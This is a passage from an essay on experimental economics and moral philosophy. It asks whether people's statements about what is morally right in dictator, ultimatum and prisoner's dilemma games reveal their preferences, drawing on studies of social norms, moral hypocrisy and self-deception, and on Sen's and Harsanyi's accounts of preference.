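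Other dictators' choices have no effect on anyone's money in this game, so neither a selfish dictator nor one who dislikes inequality has any reason to care about them. This makes the result good evidence that people follow rules conditionally. But it also weakens the link between moral answers and behaviour, because if a survey participant who says "half" is reporting what people approve of, that answer may be a poor predictor of what the participant will do when other dictators keep everything.

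The influence of expected behaviour varies between experiments. In a field experiment in Mexico, Brañas-Garza (2009, *Expected Behavior in the Dictator Game*) found that dictators' predictions were uncorrelated with what they gave. Capraro and Rand's labels affected choices far more than information about earlier players did. Many dictators also show little interest in learning the norm. Xiao and Bicchieri (2012, *Words or deeds?*) report that most looked at information about others' behaviour or opinions when it was free, but more than 80% would not pay even a very small amount for it. They may have thought they already knew the norm, or preferred not to know it.

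Other people's opinions about what is appropriate can affect giving when nothing contradicts them. In *Partial Norms*, d'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2019) had dictators divide €10 and doubled whatever they gave, so that the right amount was unclear. Giving €3 makes the two people nearly equal, while giving all €10 produces the largest total. Before playing, participants saw what earlier respondents had called socially appropriate. Those who saw lower amounts gave less. When the amounts shown had the same average but were more spread out, average giving was about the same, but individual gifts varied more.

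This apparently direct effect of the social norm may have come through other beliefs. In a separate experiment, d'Adda and colleagues found that the information changed beliefs about others' standards most, but it also changed what participants expected others to do and what they themselves thought was right. Dictators who learned that people approve of small gifts may have given less because they expected other dictators to give little, or because they had changed their minds about what is right.

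### A harvest custom that most people would change

In a village in southern China, households of the Derung, a small ethnic group, often farm a plot together. By custom each household takes an equal share of the harvest, however many workers it sent. Most of the villagers would replace this rule, but they still follow it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, asked the people who make each household's farming decisions about the custom and had many of them play an ultimatum game based on it.

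The proposer divided 50 jin (25 kg) of rice with an anonymous responder. In one treatment, the proposer's household had supplied two workers and the responder's had supplied one. Dividing the rice by labour would give the responder about 17 jin, while the custom would give 25. Of 21 proposers, 13 offered at least 25 jin, but only 4 of those 13 thought that equal shares by household were the best division.

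Proposers had little reason to fear the consequences of offering less. Nineteen of 20 responders said they would accept 17 jin, the same number as would accept 25. In a survey after the game, 51 of 72 participants correctly guessed that most villagers preferred division by labour. Few people, then, were following the custom because they wrongly thought it was popular. Asked about real harvests, 57 of 60 villagers said either that others would not care if someone proposed division by labour, or that they did not know how others would react.

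Eight proposers preferred division by labour, knew that most others did too, and still offered 25 jin. All eight said they wanted to follow tradition. One explained, "What people think is just what people think," and added that people do what they have always done.

Expected behaviour influenced these proposers more than approval did, as it had with Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators. But when asked for the best division, they named one that differed from the custom, so they were not reporting what people in the village do. They could still have been reporting what people in the village approve of, because most villagers approved of the same division. Yan and colleagues think instead that villagers guessed at others' opinions by assuming that others agreed with them.

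The numbers are small, and nobody asked the proposers whether they knew that low offers would be accepted. Some villagers also defended the custom as fair or good when talking about real harvests. They may separate tradition from morality less than their answers about the best division suggest.

### Whose standard people follow

The best reply to the social norm view is that people may have personal standards that differ from the group's, and may act on them. The Derung proposers provide some evidence for this. Seventeen of the 21 thought an unequal division was best. Nine of those 17 followed the custom anyway, but the other eight offered less than half, which matched their own opinion or at least went in its direction.

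The dictator game rarely shows whether players follow their own moral views or the group's, because the two usually agree. Krupka and Weber's formula and Capraro and Perc's both add money to a weighted rating of the choice, but Krupka and Weber use the group's rating and Capraro and Perc use the player's own. Nearly everyone privately calls giving half right and expects others to approve of it, so either rating will predict much the same choices. The success of Krupka and Weber's formula is therefore not evidence against Capraro and Perc's. Asking where the standard came from doesn't help either, since a person may learn a rule from the group and later hold to it when the group does not.

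To separate social norms from personal norms, researchers need people whose own view differs from what they believe the group approves of, and who expect the same behaviour from others. In a private choice, these people are guided by the social norm if they follow the group's view and by a personal norm if they follow their own. Catola and colleagues, among others, have asked the same participants about both views, which makes this comparison possible.

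A different test is needed to find out whether the moral answer itself reports the group's view. Researchers could tell participants, truthfully, that most people approve of a smaller gift, and then ask what is morally right. Participants who had only been reporting the group's view should change their answer. The results of d'Adda and colleagues suggest that some would, because the information in their study changed opinions about what is right, though less than it changed beliefs about others' standards. But a changed answer would be ambiguous, since people may treat others' opinions as evidence about what is right. If participants kept saying "half" after learning that most people disagreed, they could not be reporting the group's view.

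## The view that the answers are self-flattery or after-the-fact excuses

A survey participant can say that giving half is right without giving up any money, and saying so makes them sound decent. A sceptic can therefore accept that nearly everyone calls sharing right and still doubt that the answers reveal much about why people share. The psychologist Daniel Batson makes a similar argument in *Moral masquerades* (2008), where he reports little evidence that people want to be moral and considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy, whose goal is to "appear moral yet, if possible, avoid the cost of being moral".

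People do sometimes use the word "fair" to their own advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an ultimatum game in which Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan had proposers divide $10 with responders who did not know the total. The average offer was $3.54. It fell to $2.61 when offers were labeled "this is fair" and rose to $4.67 when a third party was going to judge each offer's fairness. But these proposers could earn more if the responder believed the label. The survey participants had nothing to gain by persuading anyone, so if their answers were insincere, they must have had other reasons.

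Four possible reasons predict different things:

| Reason for calling sharing right | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| **Pleasing the experimenter** | People follow hints about what the researchers approve of |
| **Wanting to seem moral to oneself** | People keep up an appearance of fairness even in private |
| **Choosing the principle that pays** | People appeal to whichever principle costs them least |
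| **Justifying a choice already made** | People adjust their standards to fit what they have done |

Survey researchers use the term "social desirability bias" for the tendency to give answers that sound good. It can come from a wish to please the experimenter or to think well of oneself.

Capraro and Rand's survey participants had not played the games, so they could not have been justifying an earlier choice. Plaß did question people who had played, and they approved of a fair share about as often as people who had not yet chosen. Self-interest is also unlikely to explain the 89%, because a self-serving participant who imagined being the dictator should have said that it was right to keep most of the money. It is harder to rule out that participants wanted to please the experimenter or seem moral.

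### Batson's coin

Batson and colleagues (1997, *In a Very Different Voice*) gave 80 female students a choice much like the dictator's in a dictator game. Each student had to assign one of two tasks to herself and the other to a second participant who, unknown to her, did not exist. Correct answers in the better task earned tickets for a $30 raffle. The other task earned nothing, and students read in the instructions that most people found it dull. Each student chose in private and believed the other person would think the tasks had been assigned by chance.

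In the first study, the experimenters did not mention morality beforehand, and 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task. Only one of them said afterwards that this was the morally right way to assign the tasks. On a scale from 1 to 9, the 16 rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average, while the four who gave the better task away rated theirs above 8.

We would expect this pattern if moral answers have little influence on conduct, but it is poor evidence of self-flattery. Students looking for an excuse could have said that taking the better task was right. Fifteen of the 16 did not, so they were hardly adjusting their standards to fit their choice.

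In the second study, students could look fair by tossing a coin. The experimenters supplied one, with a note saying that most participants thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, for example by a coin toss. Ten students tossed the coin, and nine of them ended up with the better task. If all ten had tossed fairly and followed the result, nine or more would have got the better task only about 1% of the time, so some almost certainly ignored or manipulated the result. Of the ten who did not toss the coin, nine also took the better task. Yet the students who tossed the coin rated their conduct at 7.3, while those who did not rated theirs at 4.0.

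In the third study, the experimenter offered to assign the tasks, and students knew in advance which one they would get. When it was the better task, 17 of 20 accepted the offer and rated their conduct at 7.1. Students in the first study had secured the better task just as knowingly but rated themselves much lower. This fits the idea that people choose a procedure that benefits them and take moral credit for following it. However, 11 of 20 also accepted when they would get the worse task. These students may have wanted to be fair, or may simply have gone along with the experimenter.

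### Whether the cheats thought well of themselves

The average rating of 7.3 for everyone who tossed the coin combines honest winners with people who lost and took the better task anyway. Batson and colleagues therefore refined the design in *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999). In one study, they labelled the two sides of the coin to show who would get the better task, so that nobody could misread the result. Of the 28 people who tossed it, 24 took the better task, although only about 14 would be expected to win it by chance. Batson and colleagues concluded that people deceive themselves by not comparing what they do with their own standard.

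In a 2002 study, the researchers secretly observed how the coin fell. Of the 32 people who tossed it, 16 either got a result that favoured the other person or manipulated the result, for instance by tossing again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, these 16 rated their conduct at 5.6 on average, compared with 7.5 for honest winners and 3.9 for people who took the better task without a toss. The cheats seem to have given themselves some credit for tossing a coin, even though it made no difference. But 5.6 is close to the middle of the scale, so much of the high average in the earlier study probably came from honest winners.

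These ratings are the best evidence in the series that people want to seem moral to themselves, because the students tossed the coin alone. But the ratings went to the experimenters, who had also suggested the coin, so a wish to please them could produce the same pattern. Some students were probably also thinking of the other participant. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie 2015) reports that 80% used the coin when they expected the other person to learn how the tasks had been assigned, compared with half otherwise, but they took the better task just as often.

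Batson and colleagues also had some people choose while facing a mirror, which was meant to make them more aware of their own standards. Of those who tossed the coin in front of the mirror, 50% took the better task, as expected from a fair coin, compared with 85% when the mirror faced the wall. Judging from the percentages, only ten people tossed the coin in front of the mirror.

When nobody had mentioned a standard beforehand, people in front of the mirror instead brought their standards into line with their behaviour. Sie reports that four of them said taking the better task was most moral, five said there was no morally right way to assign the tasks, and six named a random method or giving the better task away. This is the clearest support in the series for justification after the fact, but it comes from about 15 people.

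A larger study using Batson's materials replicated the selfish choices but not the effect of the mirror. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, tested 161 students. With no mirror, 75% took the better task, compared with 71% of those facing one mirror and 78% of those surrounded by an array of mirrors. Only two students said that taking the better task was the most moral choice.

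Cheating was less common than in Batson's studies. Of the 81 students who tossed the coin, 57 took the better task, when chance would predict about 40. The other 24 gave it away, so perhaps half of those who lost the toss accepted the result. Students who lost and took the better task anyway rated their conduct at 5.1, compared with 7.7 for winners who took it and 4.3 for students who took it without a toss. The winners' ratings differed significantly from those of both other groups, but Defever reports no such difference between the students who cheated and those who did not toss the coin. People appear to get little if any moral credit from a sham toss.

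Sie also questions whether the students did anything wrong. Suppose two strangers kneel to pick up somebody's dropped groceries and notice an expensive bracelet at the same moment. Each has an equal claim to it, and tossing a coin seems natural. If one of them arrives first and sees the bracelet alone, few people would think that person had to offer the latecomer an equal chance. A student who happens to be assigning the tasks may be more like the person who arrives first. The experimenters suggest that the two participants have equal claims when they ask what is fair or provide a coin.

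The same could be true of the economic games. Asking participants what is morally right implies that dividing 10 cents is a moral matter, which some of them might not otherwise have thought. They would then be following the experimenter's lead, although they might also believe their answers.

### Leaving the game unseen

A dictator who gives money may want the recipient to have it, or may want to avoid disappointing the recipient. To separate these motives, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, had 40 dictators decide how to divide $10, then offered them $9 to leave instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn there had been a game. A selfish dictator would do better to stay and keep all $10, and one who cared about the recipient could stay, keep $9 and give $1. Even so, 11 of the 40 (28%) left, and in a second study 9 of 21 (43%) did.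 Across the two studies, 17 of the 43 dictators who had decided to give something withdrew the gift by leaving.

Dana and colleagues tested whether the dictators had left only because the experimenters offered them the chance. They offered the same $9 to leave to 24 other dictators, whose recipients would receive any gift as an unexplained addition to their pay for another task. Only one of these dictators accepted. A wish to please the experimenter would have affected both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. A wish to seem moral to oneself does not easily explain it either, since dictators who kept the money would know what they had done in both versions.

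The dictators who left seem to have cared what the recipient would think, even though the recipient would never know who they were. This motive is similar to wanting to seem moral to oneself, but it depends on another person's opinion. It cannot explain the survey answers, because survey participants had no recipient to disappoint. But it means that some dictators who give half do so for a reason other than thinking that half is right.

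Dana and colleagues suggest a formula for such people. If a dictator gives *g* dollars and thinks the recipient expects *e* dollars, the outcome is worth

10 − *g* − *s* × |*e* − *g*|,

where *s* is how much the dictator minds departing from the recipient's expectation. Suppose the recipient expects $5. A dictator with an *s* above 1 gives $5, an outcome worth 5. A dictator with an *s* below 1 gives nothing, which is worth 10 − 5*s*. Leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who has never heard of the game expects nothing. Everyone with an *s* above 0.2 should therefore leave, including everyone who would otherwise have given $5.

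Yet 26 of the 61 dictators in the two studies gave something and stayed. The formula can explain their choice only if they thought recipients expected no more than a dollar. In the version where recipients never heard of the game, 13 of 24 dictators still gave something. Dana and colleagues accept that some people care about the recipient. They also found that participants disagreed about what is right, with some saying in interviews that one ought to keep all $10.

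### When dictators can take money

The experiment in which John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let some dictators take a dollar, had two further versions. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, also let dictators take up to $5, in one version after both players had earned their money:

| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something | Average result for the recipient |
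|---|---|---|
| **Give up to $5** | 71% | Gained $1.33 |
| **Give up to $5 or take $1** | 35% | Gained $0.33 |
| **Give or take up to $5** | 10% | Lost $2.48 |
| **Give or take up to $5, after both players had earned their money** | 6% | Lost $1.00 |

A dictator who gives $2 because he prefers the resulting division could still give $2 when he is also allowed to take money. List suggests that the option to take changes what counts as selfish. Giving nothing looks entirely selfish when a dictator can only give, but if he could have taken $5, leaving the recipient's money alone may look quite decent, so he can avoid appearing selfish without giving away any of his own money.

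This explanation fits a wish to seem moral to oneself, but the results fit a wish to please the experimenter equally well. List points out that the ordinary game strongly hints at sharing, because an authority figure hands the dictator some money and asks whether they would like to share it. Adding the option to take money gives a different hint. List acknowledges that the experiment can't identify which mechanism was responsible.

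People's moral judgements may have changed along with their giving, so the drop in giving does not show that the judgements are insincere. Krupka and Weber's raters judged giving nothing much less harshly when the dictator could have taken a dollar. Dictators also showed some restraint in every version. Among those who had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took, although they could have taken $5 from a stranger.

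### Choosing between honesty and equality

People who want to appear moral cheaply have more room to do so when two moral principles conflict. Barron, Stüber and van Veldhuizen (2022), in *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game*, created such a conflict for 120 decision makers in Berlin. Each clicked on a box to reveal a number from 0 to 10 and then reported a number. The decision maker received that many euros, and another participant received the rest of the €10. A person who saw an 8 could tell the truth and earn €8, report 5 and divide the money equally, or report 10 and keep everything. (The decision maker could also report 0 and give everything away.)

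Honesty is expensive after a low number and equality is expensive after a high one. The decision makers mostly chose the cheaper principle:

| Number seen | Divided equally | Told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 5** | 47% | 14% |
| **Above 5** | 9% | 75% |

These results strongly support the idea that people choose whichever principle pays them more. It is less clear that they deceive themselves in doing so, because a person's choice can change with the money at stake even if their values do not. Suppose that, for someone, telling a lie and leaving an unequal division each feel as bad as losing €6. After seeing an 8, this person values the truth at 8 − 6 = 2, an equal division at 5 − 6 = −1 and keeping everything at 10 − 12 = −2, so they tell the truth. After seeing a 2, they value the truth at 2 − 6 = −4 and the other two options the same as before, so they divide the money equally.

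Barron and colleagues tested whether people had talked themselves into the convenient principle. The participants then made a similar report that divided money between two other people, so their own earnings were no longer at stake. If those who had seen a high number had persuaded themselves that honesty mattered more, they should have remained more honest than those who had seen a low one. The rates were similar, with 38% telling the truth after an earlier high number and 33% after a low one. The earlier number did not significantly affect how participants compared honesty and equality when they rated what was socially appropriate.

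People also kept everything less often when honesty and equality were both at stake (27%) than in an ordinary dictator game (52%) or a game where only honesty was at stake (46%). Barron and colleagues' model predicts this drop if people have stable values, because keeping everything breaks two principles instead of one. It predicts more selfishness if people can bend their values to suit themselves. A sample of 120 could still have missed a small shift in opinion. The researchers tested for one in new ways in a 2024 online replication, *Mechanisms of Moral Motive Selection*.

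### Remembering more generosity than there was

People may also protect their self-image by misremembering what they did. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) had people divide money with five different partners in turn. A few minutes later, after some unrelated questions, the experimenters unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given on average and paid them for accuracy. In four of the five experiments (3,190 people in all), participants had also stated beforehand the least a dictator could acceptably give or the most a dictator could acceptably keep.

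People who had given less than they thought was fair tended to remember giving more than they had. People who had met their own standard did not, even if that standard was low and they had given little. People who had given more than their standard did not tend to remember giving less. This counts against the possibility that participants had forgotten their gifts and were guessing from what they thought was fair, since the people who had given more than their standard would then have guessed too low.

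In the last experiment, people had to carry out another participant's choices and were told that they weren't responsible for the result. Those who still felt partly responsible remembered gifts below their own standard as larger than they were, while those who felt no responsibility remembered even such gifts accurately. This comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one, because people who feel responsible despite such instructions may also differ from the others in other ways.

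Participants who remembered correctly had little reason to lie to look better, because lying would have cost them part of their bonus and the researchers already knew the true figures. In one experiment, Carlson and colleagues also measured participants' tendency to give answers that sound good, and controlling for it did not change the results. The findings are therefore better explained by a wish to seem moral to oneself than by a wish to please the experimenter. They are also evidence against the idea that people adjust their standards to suit their conduct, because participants who fell short of a standard they had already committed to seem to have adjusted their memory instead.

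In the three experiments where people stated a standard and then chose freely, 1,104 of 1,547 (71%) gave at least as much as they had called acceptable, so they had no need to misremember. People's standards also correlated closely with what they gave (between 0.55 and 0.78). The 71% is not directly comparable with Capraro and Rand's results, because the least that is acceptable may be well below half. People may also have given more to be consistent with what they had just said. Even so, if moral answers were empty, we would not expect such a close relationship.

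The sceptical view is better supported when it comes to people's general claims to virtue. In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay had 369 dictators rate themselves and the average person on traits such as "fair", "honest" and "manipulative". Dictators who considered themselves far more moral than average did not give more or less of their 30 cents than the others did. The smallest amount that people say is acceptable to give predicts what they will give much better than their claims to be fair do.

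### Why deceive oneself, and why a sincere judgement can lose

Self-deception would be pointless if people did not care about being moral. A dictator who thought it acceptable to give 10% would have no reason to misremember it as 20%. Sie takes Batson's results as a sign that people care about morality so much that they may misjudge their own motives.

The evidence of self-deception suggests that people's moral judgements are sincere, because a private failure can threaten someone's good opinion of themselves only if they accept the standard they have failed to meet. Vanity may still be part of the reason they act on those judgements. As a sceptic could point out, many people in these experiments may want to think of themselves as moral without wanting to be moral, just as people may want to believe they are fit without wanting to exercise.

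Self-interest can also outweigh a sincere moral judgement. Most of the students in Batson's first study wanted the raffle tickets and admitted that taking the better task was not the right thing to do. When the worse task carried the threat of electric shocks, Sie reports, only 30% tossed the coin and everyone took the better task. They need not have changed their minds about fairness, since being fair now meant risking electric shocks.

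People choose quite differently when they have nothing to lose. In the part of Barron and colleagues' experiment where participants divided money between two others, 95% either told the truth or divided it equally. Like survey answers, those choices cost the participants nothing, but they had real consequences for other people.

Batson also found that imagining themselves in another person's place can make people act more fairly, even when they lose by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a study in which participants were due to receive two raffle tickets for each correct answer while the other person received none. They could change this to one ticket each, and 38% did. Among participants who had first imagined themselves in the other person's place, 83% did. The instruction may have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see, and Batson considers the effects of such exercises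 limited. But those who made the change gave up half of their own tickets, a larger sacrifice than answering a survey question.

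## What it would mean for an answer to reveal a preference

Suppose someone says in a survey that half is the right amount to give, and later, as the dictator in a dictator game, keeps all 10 cents. On one common use of the word "preference", this person prefers keeping the money, and the survey answer revealed no preference. On another, the answer revealed a preference for giving half, but the person wanted the money more. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything this person thinks and does and still disagree about whether the answer revealed a preference. Economists and philosophers have used the word for at least four things: a pattern in a person's choices, the overall ranking of options that settles a choice, one consideration that enters into that ranking, and the ranking a person would hold from an impartial standpoint.

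### A pattern in a person's choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). On this definition, known as revealed preference, a person who takes *x* when *y* is also available has revealed a preference for *x* over *y*. The theory has some content because it requires choices to be consistent. For example, removing options that a person would not have chosen anyway should not change the choice.

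People can break this rule out of politeness. The encyclopedia entry describes a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange.

Some dictators probably break this rule too. In List's experiment, 29% of dictators gave nothing when they could only give, but about 45% neither gave nor took when they could also take a dollar. If everyone followed the rule, adding the option to take could have lowered the share who did nothing, but not raised it. Unless the rise was due to chance, some people would give in the first version and do nothing in the second.

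A defender of the theory can reply that giving nothing is a different option when one could have taken a dollar, just as an equal division is a different option when the instructions call it nice. This makes the choices consistent again, but if any change in the situation can create a new option, hardly any choice could count as inconsistent.

In this sense of the word, a moral answer can't reveal a preference about dividing money, because the survey participants didn't divide any. But picking one of eleven amounts on a questionnaire is also a choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that researchers can treat answers as verbal behaviour, on a par with other behaviour. The answer then reveals a preference for giving that answer. A person might have that preference because they believe the answer or because it sounds decent.

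In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) objected that revealed preference makes everyone look self-interested by definition. If a person's utility is only a numerical record of what they choose, a consistent egoist and a consistent altruist both maximise their own utility in this "enchanted world of definitions". Sen also thought the approach leaves out other information about what people prefer and infers too much from choices, which may be compromises among several considerations.

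### The ranking that settles a choice, and what goes into it

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. He also argues that by "preferences" economists always mean total preferences, which rank the options by everything the person cares about. A person's choice depends on both this ranking and their beliefs. For example, a player may like mutual cooperation best but defect because they expect their partner to defect. A researcher who saw only the choice could easily get that player's ranking wrong.

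A person's answer about what is morally right reveals their total preference only if their moral views determine that preference. The survey asked what was right, whereas "What would you do?" comes closer to asking for a total preference.

Many philosophers, and some economists, also recognise partial preferences, which rank options in one respect only. Someone choosing a building design may rank the designs one way by cost and another by beauty. Likewise, a dictator may rank giving half first by rightness and keeping everything first by money. A moral answer fits this sense of "preference" much better. In Capraro and Perc's formula, the rating *P* is a partial ranking by rightness and *μ* is the weight the person gives it. The survey measured only *P*, so even complete agreement that half is right would leave *μ* unknown.

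Some writers doubt that people have such weights before they choose. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that deciding partly consists of giving weights to one's reasons, not just discovering them. Others think that people construct their total preferences when asked, and that the setting and wording influence the result. If they are right, a dictator may have no settled *μ* for researchers to uncover. An estimated weight would then describe how people balanced money and morality in one experiment, and could well change in the next.

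### The impartial standpoint

John Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955) separates a person's subjective preferences from their ethical preferences. Subjective preferences are what the person actually prefers, for whatever reason, and ethical preferences are what they would prefer on impersonal grounds alone. To judge on impersonal grounds, people ask what they would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position.

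The survey answers don't fit Harsanyi's test for an ethical preference well, even though calling an act morally right sounds like stating one. Someone with an equal chance of being the dictator or the recipient can expect 5 cents on average, whatever the dictator gives. If they care only about that average, all eleven possible gifts are equally good. Giving half is better if they want to avoid the risk of getting very little. That risk hardly matters with 10 cents at stake, yet 89% of participants named half as the morally right gift.

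The mismatch is clearer in the Trade-Off Game. Everyone earns at least as much from the unequal division as from the equal one, so even a very cautious person who didn't know which position they would occupy should choose the unequal one. Yet 77% of survey participants said the equal division was right when the instructions called it "nice". They could have been stating an ethical preference of Harsanyi's kind only if they thought people mind earning less than others.

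In the prisoner's dilemma, handing over the money costs the player 10 cents and earns the partner 20, so it raises the average by 5 cents whatever the partner does. The impartial ranking therefore places handing the money over above keeping it, even when the partner keeps theirs. But the Nottingham students in Cubitt and colleagues' study mildly approved of contributing nothing when the other person had contributed nothing. Ordinary moral answers seem to reflect ideas about equality and reciprocity that this test leaves out.

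Sen found Harsanyi's distinction useful but too simple. People may make sacrifices for their neighbourhood or social class, which is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for everyone. The Derung villagers who offered an equal share of rice out of respect for tradition don't fit neatly into either category.

### Ranking the same outcomes by interest and by morality

Sen distinguished two reasons for helping others, sympathy and commitment, that revealed preference theory treats alike. Helping out of sympathy makes the helper better off, because the other person's welfare affects the helper's own. A person acting from commitment chooses an option they expect to leave them worse off than another available one, often because they think it is right.

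He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second points out that this is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing, so his anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, though a sceptic might suspect that he would not have taken it at all. Either way, his anger is evidence about his motives that his answer alone could not provide.

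In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can likewise rank the outcomes in one order by interest and in another by morality. Consider a player who thinks that the worst thing one can do is exploit a partner who cooperates:

| Outcome | Player earns, partner earns | Rank by own earnings | Rank by morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hand over** | 20, 20 | 2nd | 1st |
| **Both keep** | 10, 10 | 3rd | 2nd |
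| **Player hands over, partner keeps** | 0, 30 | 4th | 3rd |
| **Player keeps, partner hands over** | 30, 0 | 1st | 4th |

Players who rank outcomes by their own earnings always do better by keeping the money. Players who rank outcomes by morality do better by handing it over if the partner hands over (1st instead of 4th), and by keeping it if the partner keeps (2nd instead of 3rd). A player who expects the partner to keep the money will therefore keep it too, whichever ranking they follow. Someone who sees only that choice can't tell whether the player acted on self-interest or on a moral view combined with an expectation that the partner would keep the money.

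If a player who understands the game hands over the money, we can rule out that the player ranks outcomes only by their own earnings. But we can't conclude that the player acted on morality, since someone who dislikes inequality could make the same choice.

Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, proposed that people can also rank the rankings themselves. He later explained in *Rational Fools* that players can ask which preferences they would like the other player to have and then, somewhat in the spirit of Kant, consider having those preferences or acting as if they did. Two players who act on the moral ranking, and trust each other to do so, each earn more than two who try to maximize their own earnings. Each may therefore decide that it is better to act on the moral ranking, while still wanting the 30 cents. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude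 that they did not want the 30 cents.

Capraro and Rand's players had correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most. This counts against some game theorists' suggestion that people cooperate because they are not sophisticated enough to see that defecting pays. Sen thought that cooperators might be more sophisticated than the theory allowed. The players' correct answers aren't evidence that they reasoned as he described, since people could cooperate from a much simpler sense of duty.

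Ranking the rankings also allows for partial success in acting morally. Suppose a dictator can give 5 cents, 3 cents or nothing, and gives 3. The moral order is 5, 3, 0, and the selfish order is 0, 3, 5. A moral code might place the ranking this dictator acts on below the most moral one but above the selfish one. The survey question is about the most moral ranking, while the game shows only which option came first in the ranking the dictator acted on. Choices can reveal at most the ranking behind them, so Sen wanted economists to use introspection and conversation as well.

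People can also rank preferences by which ones they would like to have, as when someone wishes they enjoyed smoking less. A participant who says that half is right may be expressing a similar wish to care less about the money.

Sen thought that this approach could clarify weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A dictator who keeps the money is weak-willed if they think that giving half would be best, all things considered, but not if they think that half is morally right and would still, on balance, rather have the money. Revealed preference rules out the first case, because it treats whatever the dictator did as what they preferred. The survey question can't distinguish the two cases, since the dictator would say in both that half is right. Researchers would also have to ask what the dictator thought best overall, preferably before the game.

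### Whether a sincere moral judgement must motivate

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a person could judge that cooperating is right and feel no inclination to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) calls the two sides internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists hold that moral judgements motivate people only in combination with something else, such as sympathy or a desire to be moral.

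Neither side thinks that this motivation must outweigh all others. Internalists can accept that someone called cooperation right and still defected, because the person may have wanted the money more. They also allow that depression or weakness of will can remove moral motivation altogether. But if someone unaffected by these had no motivation at all to cooperate, internalists conclude that the person did not really judge cooperation to be right. The person may have used "right" in what the philosopher R. M. Hare called an inverted commas sense, like an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge that the crime was "wrong" in the hope of a shorter sentence. A survey participant who only reported what other people approve of would be using the word in a similar way.

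Externalists accept all these explanations and add that the defector may have sincerely judged that cooperation was right but not cared. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also point to everyday examples, including psychopaths and people with depression. In their view, the usual link between judgement and motivation is a fact about human psychology. The philosopher David Brink argues that the link can be widespread and predictable without being necessary.

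Under Capraro and Perc's formula, a single choice can settle little of this dispute. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely thinks an act right normally has a *μ* above zero, while externalists hold that it can be exactly zero. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a small *μ* keeps the 10 cents, just as a player with a *μ* of zero does. The two could choose differently if the right act cost nothing, since even a slight moral motive should then be enough unless another motive opposed it. If someone still did not act, an internalist could question whether they sincerely thought the act right.

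The same difficulty arises with evidence from brain damage. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued that patients with injuries to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are counterexamples to one form of internalism. These patients reason about moral questions at a normal level but often fail to act accordingly, and they lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged material. Critics reply that the patients may be motivated after all, or may use moral words only in Hare's inverted commas sense.

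Some internalists have weakened their claim to allow for people who lose their motivation. Someone might spend 20 years helping the sick and poor, then no longer feel moved to do it while still thinking she ought to. On the weaker view, her present judgement can be sincere because related judgements, such as her own in the past, did motivate her. Similarly, a survey participant could sincerely believe in sharing but not be moved to share when only a stranger's 10 cents is at stake, if the same belief moves them when the stakes are higher.

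One argument in this debate concerns the motive that Capraro and Rand attribute to their players. Michael Smith, an internalist, points out that people's motivation tends to follow their moral opinions. If a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith argues that externalists can explain this only by supposing that she has a general desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He calls this desire "a fetish or moral vice", because good people care directly about things like fairness and the welfare of those they love.

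Sigrun Svavarsdottir, an externalist, replies that a person can both want to be moral and care about others directly. Someone may first help a stranger out of a desire to be moral and then come to care about the stranger. Smith's complaint is also about good people, so it isn't evidence that ordinary players lack a general desire to do right.

Internalists and externalists agree that sincere moral judgements usually motivate people, but neither view specifies how strongly. So even if philosophers settled the dispute, they could not use the fact that 81% called cooperation right to predict how many people would cooperate.

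### Why choices need interpreting too

The same gift of 5 cents can come from moral conviction, a dislike of inequality, a social norm or a wish to please the experimenter. Sen adds that people who do their duty may also be better off for it, because they avoid the remorse they would otherwise have felt. To find out whether they acted from duty or to avoid remorse, we would have to know what they would have done if failing to do their duty had brought no remorse. Sen acknowledges that they may not know this themselves.

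Economists who distrust answers often assume that people say whatever benefits them most. Sen doubted this and mocked it with an imaginary conversation in which a stranger asks the way to the railway station. The other person points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open it and look for valuables. Most everyday exchanges would be impossible if people behaved like this. Sen also suggested that many people vote in large elections, where one vote is very unlikely to matter, simply to record their true preference. Survey participants may answer for the same reason, though some may want to flatter themselves.

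People's choices and their answers are both ambiguous evidence, but each can help to interpret the other. Suppose two dictators each give 5 cents. One says that giving less would have been wrong, while the other says that keeping everything would have been acceptable but that she was happy to share. Only their answers give us a reason to think that their motives differ. If two other people both say that giving half is right but only one of them does it, their choices suggest a difference, either in how much the judgement matters to them or in how much they want the money.

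## Whether a person's answers predict that person's choices

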